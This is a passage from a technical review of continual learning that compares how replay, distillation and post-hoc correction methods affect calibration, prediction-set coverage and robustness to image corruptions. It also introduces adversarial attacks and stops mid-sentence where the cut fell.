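| Fine-tuning | 94.2 | 12.03 ± 3.97 | 0.228 |
| Distillation without a buffer | 89.3 | 19.38 ± 5.37 | 0.391 |

Distillation without a buffer had the worst ECE, even worse than fine-tuning with no defence against forgetting. Adding distillation to replay lowered ECE by 0.24 points, far less than the variation between runs. As on EuroSAT and Split CIFAR-100, using old outputs improved calibration little compared with replay alone.

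Adding ECE to accuracy doesn't give a valid estimate of average confidence here, because the sum exceeds 100% for every strategy. For distillation without a buffer, the sum is 108.7%, so underconfidence must account for at least 4.3 of the 19.4 points of ECE. For replay with distillation, underconfidence must account for at least 2.4 of the 6.6 points.

Both the network and the method could cause this. Wang and colleagues' classifier is designed to lower its confidence on images that differ from its training data. In distillation without a buffer, the new network is also trained to match the old network's outputs on images of new materials. If the old network had low confidence on those images, the new one learns to have low confidence too, even after it can classify them correctly. A penalty on stored outputs avoids this because its targets come from the old images.

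### Language models

Two studies of language models found that calibration can get worse even when a method preserves accuracy. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) trained models on one subject and then on another, such as science questions, without replaying old examples. One method, SDFT, which uses the model's own outputs as training targets to avoid losing earlier reasoning skills, didn't protect calibration on the earlier subject. The paper calls this failure calibration forgetting.

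*Continual Calibration* (2026) measured reliability with prediction sets instead of ECE. A prediction set contains every answer whose score passes a threshold, which the experimenter sets so that the correct answer is included a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. Coverage is the share of sets that actually include it. Across three families of language models and eight training scenarios, coverage could collapse before accuracy did.

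Ten methods designed to preserve accuracy all left a substantial gap between the target and actual coverage. The paper attributes the gap to a threshold set for an earlier version of the model. Further training changes the scores, so the old threshold no longer gives the target coverage even when the model still answers correctly.

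## Correcting confidence after training

The penalty on stored outputs can leave a network badly overconfident, as it did on Split CIFAR-100 in Li and colleagues' tests. For a network trained once on a fixed dataset, the usual remedy is a small correction fitted after training. This is harder in continual learning, because the correction must be fitted on images the network hasn't trained on, and most of the old data is gone.

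### Temperature, vector and matrix scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, *T*, before softmax. Distillation does the same during training, but temperature scaling is applied only after training has finished. If a picture's logits are 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 each for cow and horse, the network's confidence in cat is 94% when *T* is 1 and 72% when *T* is 2, but cat is the top prediction at any temperature.

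The program chooses the temperature *T* by running the trained network on held-out pictures, called a validation set, and picking the value that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood. Confident mistakes on these pictures lead to a higher temperature.

Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset. Matrix scaling replaces the logits *z* with *Wz* + *b*, where *W* is a full matrix, so each new logit can depend on all the old ones. With 100 classes, temperature scaling fits 1 number, vector scaling 200 and matrix scaling 10,100. Unlike temperature scaling, vector and matrix scaling can change the predicted class. If cat has a logit of 3 and cow has 4, a multiplier of 0.5 for cow lowers its logit to 2 and changes the prediction to cat.

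A more flexible correction doesn't always improve calibration. When Li and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-100 at once, ECE was 14.60 without a correction, 7.80 with temperature scaling, 5.75 with vector scaling and 27.96 with matrix scaling, the most flexible of the three. Matrix scaling was also very sensitive to the learning rate of the fit, with its ECE ranging from about 10% to 60%.

### Why the newest task is not enough

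After the tenth task, a program without old data can only fit the correction temperature on pictures from that task. The network classifies most of those correctly, so the fitted temperature is too low for older pictures. *T-CIL* (Hwang, Kim and Whang, 2025) compared this temperature with the one that works best on test pictures from all tasks. With experience replay (ER) on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the difference grew as more tasks arrived.

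A temperature from the newest task still lowered ECE on CIFAR-100, from 27.66 to 16.28. When Yun and colleagues tried it on ImageNet with ER, ECE fell only from 29.95 to 29.66 with a buffer of 5,000 images, and rose slightly with 10,000.

The replay buffer contains old pictures, but the network has trained on them many times. Hwang and colleagues found that it classified almost all of them correctly on CIFAR-100. Fitting the temperature on these pictures therefore lowers it and makes the network even more confident.

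Keeping part of the buffer out of training would avoid this but would reduce accuracy. When Hwang and colleagues reserved a quarter of the buffer for validation, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 53.56%, compared with 56.25% when the network trained on all of it.

### Replayed calibration

Li and colleagues keep a separate buffer for the correction. Their method, replayed calibration, does the following for each task:

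1. Set aside 10% or 20% of the task's training data as a validation set.
2. Train the network on the rest, using DER++, plain replay or any other method.
3. Fit the scaling on the new validation set together with a buffer of validation examples from earlier tasks.
4. Add some of the new validation examples to that buffer.

Li and colleagues keep the scaling in place while the network trains on the next task because, in a test with matrix scaling on CIFAR-100, removing it made the network forget everything after the first task. Later training adapts to the scaling, so even temperature scaling can change accuracy in their experiments.

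The table gives ECE, in per cent, before any correction and with replayed calibration.

| Benchmark | Trained with | No correction | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | DER++ | 1.96 | 1.43 | 3.63 | 3.77 |
| Split MNIST | Replay | 3.77 | 2.24 | 4.29 | 3.76 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | DER++ | 36.45 | 27.52 | 9.59 | 8.51 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | Replay | 38.42 | 14.63 | 26.04 | 27.12 |
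| EuroSAT | DER++ | 11.29 | 9.00 | 15.45 | 10.86 |
| EuroSAT | Replay | 11.07 | 8.23 | 4.70 | 9.46 |
| Atari | DER++ | 12.51 | 6.13 | 4.69 | 3.61 |
| Atari | Replay | 48.94 | 41.12 | 13.75 | 13.46 |

On Split CIFAR-100, matrix scaling improved calibration far more than the consistency penalty did. Without correction, DER++ had an ECE only 2 points lower than replay, while matrix scaling lowered the ECE of DER++ by 28 points. The old examples were essential, since fitting matrix scaling on the newest task alone left DER++ with an ECE of 37.27.

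On Atari, plain replay had an ECE of 13.46 even with the best correction, slightly higher than DER++ without correction, so the penalty helped more than correction did. When both methods were corrected, DER++ had the lower ECE on every benchmark except EuroSAT. These comparisons use the best of three scalings, chosen after seeing the results. No scaling was best on every benchmark, so a user who had to choose one in advance would probably get worse calibration.

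Some of the improvements came with lower accuracy. Matrix scaling with replayed calibration reduced DER++'s accuracy on Atari from 32.4% to 25.6%. Li and colleagues write that it didn't substantially reduce accuracy, which is true on the three other benchmarks. For plain replay on Split CIFAR-100, temperature scaling gave the lowest ECE but cut accuracy from 40.4% to 15.3%. Vector scaling raised accuracy to 46.8%, with an ECE of 26.04.

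### T-CIL: altered pictures in place of held-out ones

Hwang and colleagues avoid storing validation pictures from old tasks. Their method, T-CIL, alters the replay pictures until the network makes mistakes on them, then fits the temperature to the altered pictures. It uses an adversarial perturbation, a small change to every pixel in the direction that raises the score of a chosen wrong class. After each task, the program does the following:

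1. Fit a temperature on a small validation set from the newest task. This is the target temperature.
2. For each class, average the last hidden layer's outputs over its buffered pictures.
3. Choose a wrong class for each buffered picture. For an old picture, take the class whose average is nearest. For a picture from the newest task, take the farthest.
4. Search for the size of perturbation at which the altered pictures from the newest task give the target temperature.
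5. Alter all buffered pictures by that amount, and fit the final temperature on them with their true labels.

A picture is easier to push towards a similar class than a dissimilar one, so the same size of change causes more mistakes on old pictures. This imitates the network's lower accuracy on old tasks.

With ER, T-CIL lowered ECE on CIFAR-100 to 5.74, compared with 16.28 for the newest-task temperature. ECE was 8.12 compared with 19.44 on Tiny-ImageNet, and 17.70 compared with 23.97 on CIFAR-10. The results depend heavily on the choice of wrong class. On CIFAR-100, ECE was between 14.5 and 16.4 when the program always chose the nearest class, always chose the farthest or chose one at random.

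T-CIL also improved most results for networks trained with distillation. The exception was WA on Tiny-ImageNet, where ECE rose from 10.97 to 11.43. WA combines distillation with a rescaling of the newest task's logits after training. Before T-CIL, its ECE on CIFAR-100 was 8.89, compared with 21.96 for EEIL, which uses distillation without that rescaling. But WA was only 3.7 points more accurate than EEIL. The large difference in ECE supports the idea that task recency bias causes much of the overconfidence.

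Of the four image-classification studies here, only the one by Li and colleagues tested a correction on top of Dark Experience Replay. The method called DER in the tables of Hwang and colleagues' and Yun and colleagues' papers is Dynamically Expandable Representation, which freezes the old parts of the network and adds a new part for each task. It does not use stored logits.

### DATS: a temperature that depends on distance

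A single temperature has to compromise between old tasks and the newest. *DATS* fitted a separate temperature to each task and found that the best value varied among old tasks and was lower for the most recent ones. Its method, Distance-Aware Temperature Scaling, estimates how far a group of pictures is from the current task:

1. Keep a buffer of validation pictures from every task, as in replayed calibration.
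2. Average the network's internal features for each class.
3. Measure the distance from each class to the nearest class in the current task, and rescale the distances to run from 0 to 1. Current classes get a distance of about 0.
4. Fit a base temperature and a weight on the distance, so that the temperature is the base plus the weighted distance.
5. At test time, match each picture in a batch to its nearest class average. Keep the most common classes until they cover 60% of the batch, average their distances and use the resulting temperature for the whole batch.

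The table compares this with replayed calibration and T-CIL, which each use one temperature for all tasks. The networks were trained with ER. The last three columns give the change in ECE on the newest task, where a positive number means the correction made calibration worse.

| Benchmark | No correction | Replayed calibration | T-CIL | DATS | Newest task, replayed calibration | Newest task, T-CIL | Newest task, DATS |
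|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30.77 | 12.18 | 12.33 | 8.80 | +7.68 | +7.34 | −2.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.55 | 10.03 | 9.56 | 7.63 | +6.44 | +7.11 | −1.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 38.09 | 14.45 | 10.48 | 11.84 | +7.24 | +16.77 | −2.66 |
| Blood cells | 16.47 | 9.91 | 10.08 | 9.87 | +12.53 | +13.31 | +0.21 |
| Skin lesions | 16.48 | 14.26 | 13.09 | 12.53 | +14.77 | +9.56 | −1.90 |

The average differences on the two medical datasets are small, and T-CIL did better than DATS on Tiny-ImageNet. DATS has its clearest advantage on the newest task, where the single-temperature methods made calibration worse on every dataset. In the medical tests, the newest classes are also the rarest, so a doctor would have little experience of their own to check the model's predictions against.

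However, DATS needs test pictures that arrive in batches from one task. Class-incremental tests normally don't provide that information, and a clinic that sees one patient at a time wouldn't have it. DATS also barely improved the overall quality of the probabilities compared with the single-temperature methods. On CIFAR-100, the average −log *p* for the correct class was 4.02 without a correction, 2.32 with either single-temperature method and 2.29 with DATS.

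### MT-CC: two temperatures, chosen picture by picture

Yun and colleagues choose a temperature for each picture, so their method doesn't need batches. They sorted CIFAR-100 test pictures into ten equal groups by the gap between the network's two highest logits. After ten tasks, the best temperature ranged from 1.58 for the group with the smallest gaps to 3.82 for the group with the largest. For a network trained on all classes at once, it stayed close to 2 in every group. Forgetting seems to lower the network's accuracy without lowering its confidence.

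Their method, MT-CC, uses two temperatures and a small extra layer that picks one of them:

1. Create validation pictures with T-CIL and split them into two halves.
2. For each picture, record the gap between the top two logits, the total probability on old classes, the total on new classes and the full list of probabilities.
3. On one half, train the extra layer to assign pictures to two groups, and fit a temperature for each group at the same time. An additional loss term penalises any difference between average confidence and accuracy within a group.
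4. Refit each group's temperature on the other half.
5. At test time, assign the picture to a group and divide its logits by that group's temperature.

The table gives ECE for networks trained with ER, averaged over the stages of training.

| Benchmark | No correction | Newest-task temperature | T-CIL | MT-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28.51 | 24.27 | 15.34 | 10.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.59 | 16.13 | 6.03 | 4.49 |
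| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.72 | 27.28 | 18.96 | 15.82 |

In Yun and colleagues' results, the gains seem to come more from the validation data than from the use of several temperatures, which they suggest as the cause. On CIFAR-100, MT-CC fitted on ordinary images from the newest task reached only 15.96, about the same as a single temperature. T-CIL's altered images brought most of the improvement, and the extra temperature brought another 1.5 points.

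The extra temperature addresses something specific to continual learning, since it made no difference for a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 at once. Using more than two groups didn't help. Knowing each picture's true task didn't help either, as a separate temperature for every task gave an ECE of 5.91.

The group with the higher temperature contained most of the newest task's pictures and many from older tasks. This is surprising if old tasks need the stronger correction. One possible reason is that when the network mistakes an old picture for a new class, the logits are much like those for a real example of that class.

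On ImageNet with a buffer of 5,000, MT-CC lowered ECE from 22.85 to 4.87 for iCaRL and from 29.95 to 12.59 for ER. Matching old outputs and correcting confidence afterwards therefore seem to work well together, although iCaRL's higher accuracy may also have helped.

### Coverage collapse in language models

*Continual Calibration* applies a similar idea to the prediction sets of language models. In its most extreme case, further training cut the coverage of Llama-3 8B's prediction sets from 92% to 61%, while the model's accuracy stayed within three points of its earlier level. Across the classification tasks, coverage fell about 3.4 times as much as accuracy.

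Coverage can collapse suddenly. After a smaller model was trained on SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive, its coverage on an unrelated reasoning task fell from 87% to 34%, while its accuracy on that task changed by only two points. The shift in the model's scores explained 89% of the variation in coverage loss, and the change in accuracy explained 18%.

The proposed remedy, calibration replay, keeps 200 labelled examples per task and never trains on them. After each round of training, it does the following for every task so far:

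1. Run the new model on the task's 200 examples and record −log *p* for each correct answer.
2. Sort the 200 scores from lowest to highest and take the 181st as the threshold.
3. For a new question from that task, include every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

The 181st score gives 90% coverage because a new question's score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places among the 200 old ones. Its chance of landing in the first 181 is 181/201, or just over 90%. This holds however much the model has changed, as long as new questions come from the same source as the stored ones.

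The table compares ways of updating the threshold for Llama-3 8B on a mixed sequence of tasks.

| Correction | Coverage lost, in points |
|---|---|
| None, old threshold kept | 33.1 |
| One threshold from the newest task | 12.8 |
| A temperature for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold from all tasks' examples | 5.6 |
| A threshold for each task | 1.8 |

Methods that preserve accuracy did much less to preserve coverage. Replaying 5% of the old training data cut the loss of accuracy from 8.3 points to 1.7, but coverage still fell by 22.8 points. With Learning without Forgetting, coverage fell by 27.9 points.

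Unlike a single shared threshold, separate thresholds for each task require knowing which task a question belongs to. Restoring coverage can also make the sets less useful. For example, a set that lists all four answers to a multiple-choice question always contains the right one but doesn't narrow the choice.

### What the corrections cost

*DATS* measured the total calibration time of the three image methods it compared across the ten tasks of CIFAR-100. Replayed calibration took 24 seconds, DATS 54 and T-CIL 511. MT-CC needs T-CIL's altered pictures, so it has to spend that time too, though its extra layer adds only 0.03% to the time needed to classify a picture.

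| Method | Held-out data | Can it change the predicted class? |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed calibration | Examples from every task | Yes, with vector or matrix scaling |
| T-CIL | Newest task only | No |
| DATS | Examples from every task | No |
| MT-CC | Newest task only | No |
| Calibration replay (language models) | 200 labelled examples per task | No |

Holding out images from the newest task lowers accuracy only slightly. For ER on CIFAR-100, holding out 500 lowered it from 56.51% to 56.25%.

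### Wrong predictions

Dividing all of a picture's logits by the same number can lower the confidence of a wrong answer but can't correct it. Larue (2026), in *When Neural Collapse Fails to Route*, measured how many errors come from choosing a class in the wrong task. The network learned CIFAR-100 in ten tasks with a buffer of 200, using a classifier that spaces the directions for all classes evenly. It was 85.5% accurate when given the task and 41.7% accurate when not. Without being given the task, it chose a class in the right task 42.8% of the time, and nearly all of those answers were also the right class.

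Fixing these errors requires changing the scores of one task's classes relative to another's. Larue tried this by fitting an offset for each task on the replay buffer, and accuracy fell to 29.9%. The network put almost every buffered image in the right task, so the problem did not show up there.

A different correction raised accuracy by 8 points, to 49.7%, without retraining the network. It also scores each picture by its distance from each class's average features, after adjusting old averages for changes in the network and allowing for how spread out each class is. It still assigned almost half the test pictures to the wrong task.

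## Effect on robustness to natural corruptions

Bhat and colleagues trained networks on clean photographs and tested them on altered ones, such as blurred, noisy or badly lit images. Every penalty on stored outputs raised average accuracy on the altered images, but for most penalties the gain is close to what their higher accuracy on clean images would produce anyway.

### Natural corruptions and CIFAR-10-C

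Natural corruptions are image changes such as noise, blur, fog or compression that no adversary has chosen. The usual test set for small images is CIFAR-10-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built in 2018. They applied 15 main types of corruption and four extra ones by computer to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, each at five levels of severity.

| Group | Main types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
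| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle |
| Blur | Defocus, glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

The network trains only on ordinary pictures, so the test shows how well it copes with changes it has never met. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *MetaMix*, define corruption robustness for continual learning as average accuracy over all tasks and all corruptions:

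$$A_C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\frac{1}{\lvert C\rvert}\sum_{c\in C}a^{c}_{T,j}$$

Here *C* is the set of corruptions, and *a* with superscript *c* is the accuracy on task *j*'s test pictures, altered by corruption *c*, after training on all *T* tasks. This is final average accuracy on altered test pictures, so it mixes forgetting with sensitivity to corruption. A network that has forgotten cats will misclassify a cat in fog, but it would also misclassify the same cat on a clear day.

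Robustness to natural corruptions differs from robustness to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image computed to make a particular network fail. It also differs from tolerance of changes to the network's weights rather than to the image.

### Results on corrupted images

Bhat and colleagues trained their networks on Sequential CIFAR-10 with a buffer of 500 images and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives mean corrupted accuracy and the average accuracy within each group of corruptions, both in per cent.

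| Penalty added to ER | All corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 22.1 | 12.7 | 21.2 | 17.7 |
| Barlow Twins | 21.2 | 22.8 | 17.0 | 23.5 | 22.0 |
| KL | 21.7 | 26.0 | 15.0 | 25.1 | 21.6 |
| SimCLR | 21.9 | 24.2 | 16.3 | 25.4 | 22.3 |
| BYOL | 22.4 | 24.6 | 18.5 | 24.4 | 22.7 |
| MSE | 22.5 | 25.5 | 16.8 | 25.6 | 22.7 |
| L1 | 22.5 | 26.9 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 22.4 |
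| L∞ | 22.6 | 25.3 | 17.2 | 25.3 | 23.2 |
| Mutual information (MI) | 23.1 | 24.3 | 17.8 | 26.6 | 23.9 |
| L2 | 25.3 | 28.9 | 19.5 | 28.2 | 25.4 |
| DINO | 25.4 | 28.4 | 19.4 | 28.9 | 25.6 |

The penalties added between 3.0 and 7.2 points to the accuracy of plain experience replay (ER). Each penalty also beat ER on every corruption, except that Barlow Twins scored 24.6% on snow and ER scored 25.2%. But all the scores are low. Guessing among ten equally common classes gives 10%, and ER scored 11.2% on motion blur and 11.3% on reduced contrast.

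The penalties rank very differently on corrupted images than on clean ones. L1 had the highest clean accuracy but is in the middle here, while DINO and MI were among the three least accurate on clean images but rank first and third. The ranking also differs from the one for calibration, as Barlow Twins had the lowest calibration error on CIFAR-10 but has the lowest corrupted accuracy of the ten penalties.

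Stricter penalties have no advantage either. L2 does well, but L1, L∞ and MSE are level with BYOL, which ignores the length of the logit vector. L2 and MSE are equally strict, yet they differ by 2.8 points. That could be due to chance or to how strongly each penalty pulls the model towards the stored predictions. Bhat and colleagues don't report how much accuracy under corruption varies between runs, so only the lead of L2 and DINO is large enough to deserve attention.

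The paper describes a test on 15 corruption types, but its figure shows 19, and the reported means match the average over all 19. The discrepancy matters little for the conclusions. Over the 15 main types alone, ER would score 17.4%, and L2 and DINO would tie at 24.4%.

### Severity and a puzzle about brightness

Bhat and colleagues don't state which corruption severity levels they used. Many studies average over all five, but some test only the highest. The choice can change how methods compare, because every method keeps most of its accuracy at the mildest level and may be close to guessing at the harshest.

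High severity alone doesn't explain these results. ER's accuracy fell from 60.9% on clean images to 25.3% on brightened ones, only slightly above the 22.3% it scored with Gaussian noise. Brightening is normally one of the mildest corruptions. Even at the highest severity, it usually lowers the accuracy of a network trained on all of CIFAR-10 at once by only a few points.

Wang and colleagues also found very large drops in accuracy, this time with the task's identity available. DER++ fell from 93.9% to 50.5% on CIFAR-10, where each task has two classes and guessing gives 50%. It fell from 75.6% to 10.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 61.3% to 9.8% on miniImageNet, about what guessing gives if each task has ten classes. The *Supplementary Material for MetaMix* (2023) describes 15 common corruptions in the test, and it is hard to see how all of them together could reduce a network to guessing.

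Continual learners may really be this fragile, or the corrupted pictures may have been preprocessed differently from the training pictures. Image networks usually receive pictures after a program has shifted and rescaled each colour channel by fixed amounts. If the corrupted pictures skip that step, even a mild corruption looks completely unfamiliar to the network. An easy check is to run the clean test pictures through the same program as the corrupted ones and see whether ER still scores about 61%, but Bhat and colleagues don't report one. Until someone repeats the test with this check and a stated severity, the absolute numbers are doubtful. The comparison between methods is probably safer, since any such error would affect all of them, though not necessarily equally.

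### Whether the gain exceeds the gain in clean accuracy

The penalties also raised accuracy on clean images by 10 to 13 points, so we would expect some gain on corrupted images. To tell whether the networks became more robust, we need to compare each network's accuracy on corrupted images with its accuracy on clean ones. Bhat and colleagues don't make this comparison, so the table gives three measures of it, calculated from their two sets of figures.

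| Penalty added to ER | Points lost to corruption | Share of clean accuracy kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Barlow Twins | 52.0 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| KL | 48.8 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| SimCLR | 52.4 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| BYOL | 51.2 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| MSE | 51.1 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| L1 | 51.9 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| L∞ | 51.2 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| MI | 47.9 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| L2 | 47.7 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
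| DINO | 46.7 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

By points lost, ER looks the most robust, but only because it had the least to lose. A network that always guesses loses nothing.

The share of clean accuracy kept is corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy. By this measure, most penalties did not improve robustness. ER kept 30% of its clean accuracy. At that rate, MSE, with 73.6% clean accuracy, would have scored 22.0% on corrupted images, and it scored 22.5%. For L2 and DINO, about half of the gain remains after this adjustment. L2 would have scored 21.8% at ER's rate and reached 25.3%.

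This measure is unfair to accurate networks when scores are near the floor. If corruption reduced both ER and MSE to guessing, ER would keep 10/60.9, or 0.16, and MSE only 10/73.6, or 0.14. The last column corrects for this. Suppose a network reads a fraction *r* of the corrupted images as well as it reads clean ones, and guesses on the rest. With clean accuracy *A* and corrupted accuracy *A*_C in per cent,

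$$A_C=rA+(1-r)\cdot 10\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{A_C-10}{A-10}$$

By this measure, every penalty made the network somewhat more robust, raising *r* from 0.16 to between 0.18 and 0.25. The smaller differences are fragile, though. If ER had scored one point higher on corrupted images, its *r* would have been 0.18, the same as for Barlow Twins. It would have needed to score more than four points higher to match L2.

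The penalties clearly improve corrupted accuracy, which is enough to guide someone choosing a network for use in bad weather. For L2 and DINO, the evidence reasonably supports the claim that matching old outputs makes a network more robust to corruption at a given clean accuracy. For the other penalties, support for that claim depends on which of two defensible measures we prefer.

### Soft targets and general features

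Bhat and colleagues explain the gain as follows:

1. With only labels to go by, ER learns features specific to the few pictures in its buffer.
2. Such features don't carry over to pictures from a different distribution, such as corrupted ones.
3. Stored outputs contain richer information about the old tasks.
4. Matching them therefore leads the network to learn more general features, which hold up better under corruption.

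There is good evidence for the first step, that replay treats its stored pictures very differently from the rest. In *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, Bonicelli, Boschini and colleagues (2022) plotted how far they could alter pictures from the first task of CIFAR-10 before the network's answer became wrong. As the network learned later tasks, the region where its answer stayed correct shrank closely around the buffered pictures and eroded around the others. On CIFAR-100, they could also partly identify which pictures were in a network's buffer from how stable its correct answer was when they randomly perturbed each picture. This was easier with smaller buffers.

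Deng and colleagues' shuffling experiments support the third step, although similarities between classes accounted for only a few points of DER++'s accuracy.

The second and fourth steps are weaker because they don't distinguish generalising to new clean images from generalising to corrupted ones. A feature learned from the buffered cats can work on every other clean photograph of a cat and still fail on a blurred one. The penalty encourages the same answer across crops and flips, but not across blur, noise or fog. If the general features came from soft targets alone, we would also expect the share of clean accuracy kept under corruption to rise for most penalties, and it didn't.

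Less task recency bias could also explain the gain. A corrupted image gives the network weaker evidence, so a bias towards the newest classes might determine more of its predictions. The results for the two best penalties, L2 and DINO, don't fit this explanation well. On Tiny-ImageNet, they left more probability on the last task (0.49 and 0.74) than MSE did (0.38), although the bias on CIFAR-10 could be different. Accuracy on corrupted images for each task would settle the question.

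### Flat minima

A second explanation concerns flat minima, where the loss rises only gently as the weights change. Buzzega and colleagues argue that flat minima matter in continual learning because training on a new task always moves the weights, and weights at a flat minimum can move further before the network fails on old tasks. They also cite work that links flatness to better results on unseen data.

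One of two flatness tests on Sequential CIFAR-10 added random noise to the weights. In this test, the loss rose more slowly for DER and DER++ than for ER and FDR.

The other measure uses the Fisher information matrix. If *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the loss on training picture *i* with respect to all the weights, and there are *N* pictures, then

$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top,\qquad \operatorname{Tr}(F)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert g_i\rVert^2$$

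*F* is a substitute for the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the loss but is too large to compute. The trace Tr(*F*) is the sum of the eigenvalues of *F*, and a lower value suggests a flatter minimum. DER++ had the lowest trace, followed by DER.

As the formula shows, the trace is the average squared length of the gradient on a single picture. Buzzega and colleagues computed it over the whole training set, including the thousands of old pictures that were not kept in the buffer. A network that has forgotten those pictures gives confident wrong answers to them, which produce large gradients. ER forgets more than DER++, so its trace could be higher even if its minimum were just as flat. The noise test is less open to this objection because it measures how the loss changes as the noise grows.

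Even if DER does reach flatter minima, we would still need evidence that this makes it more robust to corruptions, because both tests change the network and leave the pictures alone. For a single picture, we can always find a weight change that has the same effect on a first-layer unit as a change in its input. For example, a unit with weights 2 and 1 and pixel values 3 and 4 gives an output of 10, and we can lower that to 8 by darkening the first pixel from 3 to 2 or by lowering the first weight from 2 to 1⅓. But the weight change affects every other picture too, while fog or blur changes each picture in its own way, and random noise in the weights is unlikely to point in the direction that has the same effect as blur.

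Bonicelli and colleagues warn against confusing tolerance of weight changes with tolerance of input changes, and describe the link between them as open to debate. One study they cite found no theoretical connection between curvature with respect to the weights and robustness to input changes, but found in experiments that networks with higher curvature were easier to attack. Other results seem to contradict this. Bonicelli and colleagues tested the opposite direction and found that networks trained to tolerate input changes also ended at flatter minima. That doesn't show that flatness causes tolerance of input changes, so it also doesn't show that STAR, which trains directly for tolerance of weight changes, makes networks more tolerant of input changes.

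*Learning Fast, Learning Slow* (Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz, 2022) presents CLS-ER, which takes its targets from running averages of the network's weights instead of from stored logits. One average follows recent training quickly and the other changes slowly. For each buffered picture, CLS-ER uses the logits from whichever averaged copy gives the correct class more probability, and penalises the squared difference between those logits and the network's own. Arani and colleagues expect averaging to give smoother boundaries between classes. Smoother boundaries might also make the network more robust to blur and noise. On clean Tiny-ImageNet with 500 stored pictures, CLS-ER scored 31.0% and DER++ 19.4%, but this doesn't measure robustness to corruption.

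### Training for corruption directly

If robustness to corruption is the goal, training on altered pictures is the more direct route. MetaMix builds on AugMix, an earlier method for ordinary training, which works as follows:

1. Apply several short chains of random operations to a picture, such as rotating it, shifting it or reducing its range of colours.
2. Blend the results with random weights, then blend the mixture with the original picture.
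3. Make two such versions, and add a loss term that penalises differences between the network's predictions for them and for the original.

AugMix's loss term is also a consistency penalty, but it compares the network's outputs on different versions of an image at the same point in training, while DER compares its outputs on an image at different points. Only AugMix's penalty encourages the network to ignore noise or distortion.

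Wang and colleagues think that a fixed mixture of augmentations suits continual learning poorly, because the best mixture changes from task to task and a network may memorise the altered versions of the few images in its buffer. MetaMix therefore trains a small second network to choose the mixing weights. At each step, MetaMix randomly splits the augmentation operations into two sets. The main network trains on one set, and the second network learns to choose weights that also improve the main network's performance on the other, which stands in for unseen corruptions. Wang and colleagues report that MetaMix works better than existing augmentation methods and can be added to other continual learning methods.

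Khan, Rasool and Bouaynaya (2024), in *Adversarially Diversified Rehearsal Memory (ADRM)*, alter only the replayed images. They compared eleven methods on CIFAR-10 with a buffer of 1,024, using all 19 corruption types at every severity level. In the version with nine training steps, clean accuracy was 80.6% for MEMO, a method that adds new layers for each task, 74.8% for ADRM and 67.6% for ER. Under corruption, ADRM was the most accurate on 15 of the 19 types, and MEMO did poorly. The best method on clean images can therefore be a poor choice for corrupted ones, as the results for L1 and DINO also suggest. We can't tell from this test what stored logits add, because none of the eleven methods is Dark Experience Replay ("DER" here means Dynamically Expandable Representation).

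### Drones and changing light

Computer-made fog and noise only approximate real conditions. In *Continual Learning for Robust Gate Detection under Dynamic Lighting*, Qiao, Ramasamy and colleagues (2024) collected 6,760 real images by flying a racing drone through square gates in a laboratory at night, with the lights at 100%, 50%, 40%, 20% and 10% of full strength. The network had to find each gate and estimate its distance and angle. Each lighting level was one task, and the buffer held 200 images.

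The table gives average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the gates with fewer false alarms, up to a maximum of 1. The figures are means over five runs, with standard deviations.

| Method | From bright to dark | From dark to bright |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 0.50 ± 0.08 | 0.47 ± 0.03 |
| ER | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.47 ± 0.08 |
| DER | 0.64 ± 0.06 | 0.53 ± 0.05 |
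| DER++ | 0.65 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.05 |
| Joint training | 0.79 ± 0.01 | 0.79 ± 0.01 |

DER++ had the highest precision of the continual methods in both orders. From bright to dark, its lead over ER was well within the variation between runs. From dark to bright, ER was no better than plain sequential training, and DER++ gained 0.09, about as much as the variation in ER's results. For the same order, the average error in distance estimates also fell, from 0.244 for ER to 0.185 for DER++.

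These results show that stored outputs reduce forgetting when the light changes and the task stays the same. They give little evidence about robustness to unfamiliar conditions, because the network had trained on every lighting level in the test. Leaving one level out of training, such as 40%, and testing on it afterwards would measure this robustness. A filter that emphasises outlines also removed part of the difference between light and dark before the images reached the network.

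### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack needs only a tiny change because it pushes every pixel in the most harmful direction. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simple attack, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture and moves each pixel by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{adv}=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f(x),y)\big)$$

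Suppose a logit is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, and each weight has size 0.01. Moving every number by 0.03 in the worst direction changes the logit by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so they typically change the logit by about 0.02. Resistance to random noise is therefore weak evidence of resistance to attack.

Bonicelli and colleagues try to limit how much any input change can alter the output. The Lipschitz constant of a network *f* is the smallest *L* for which

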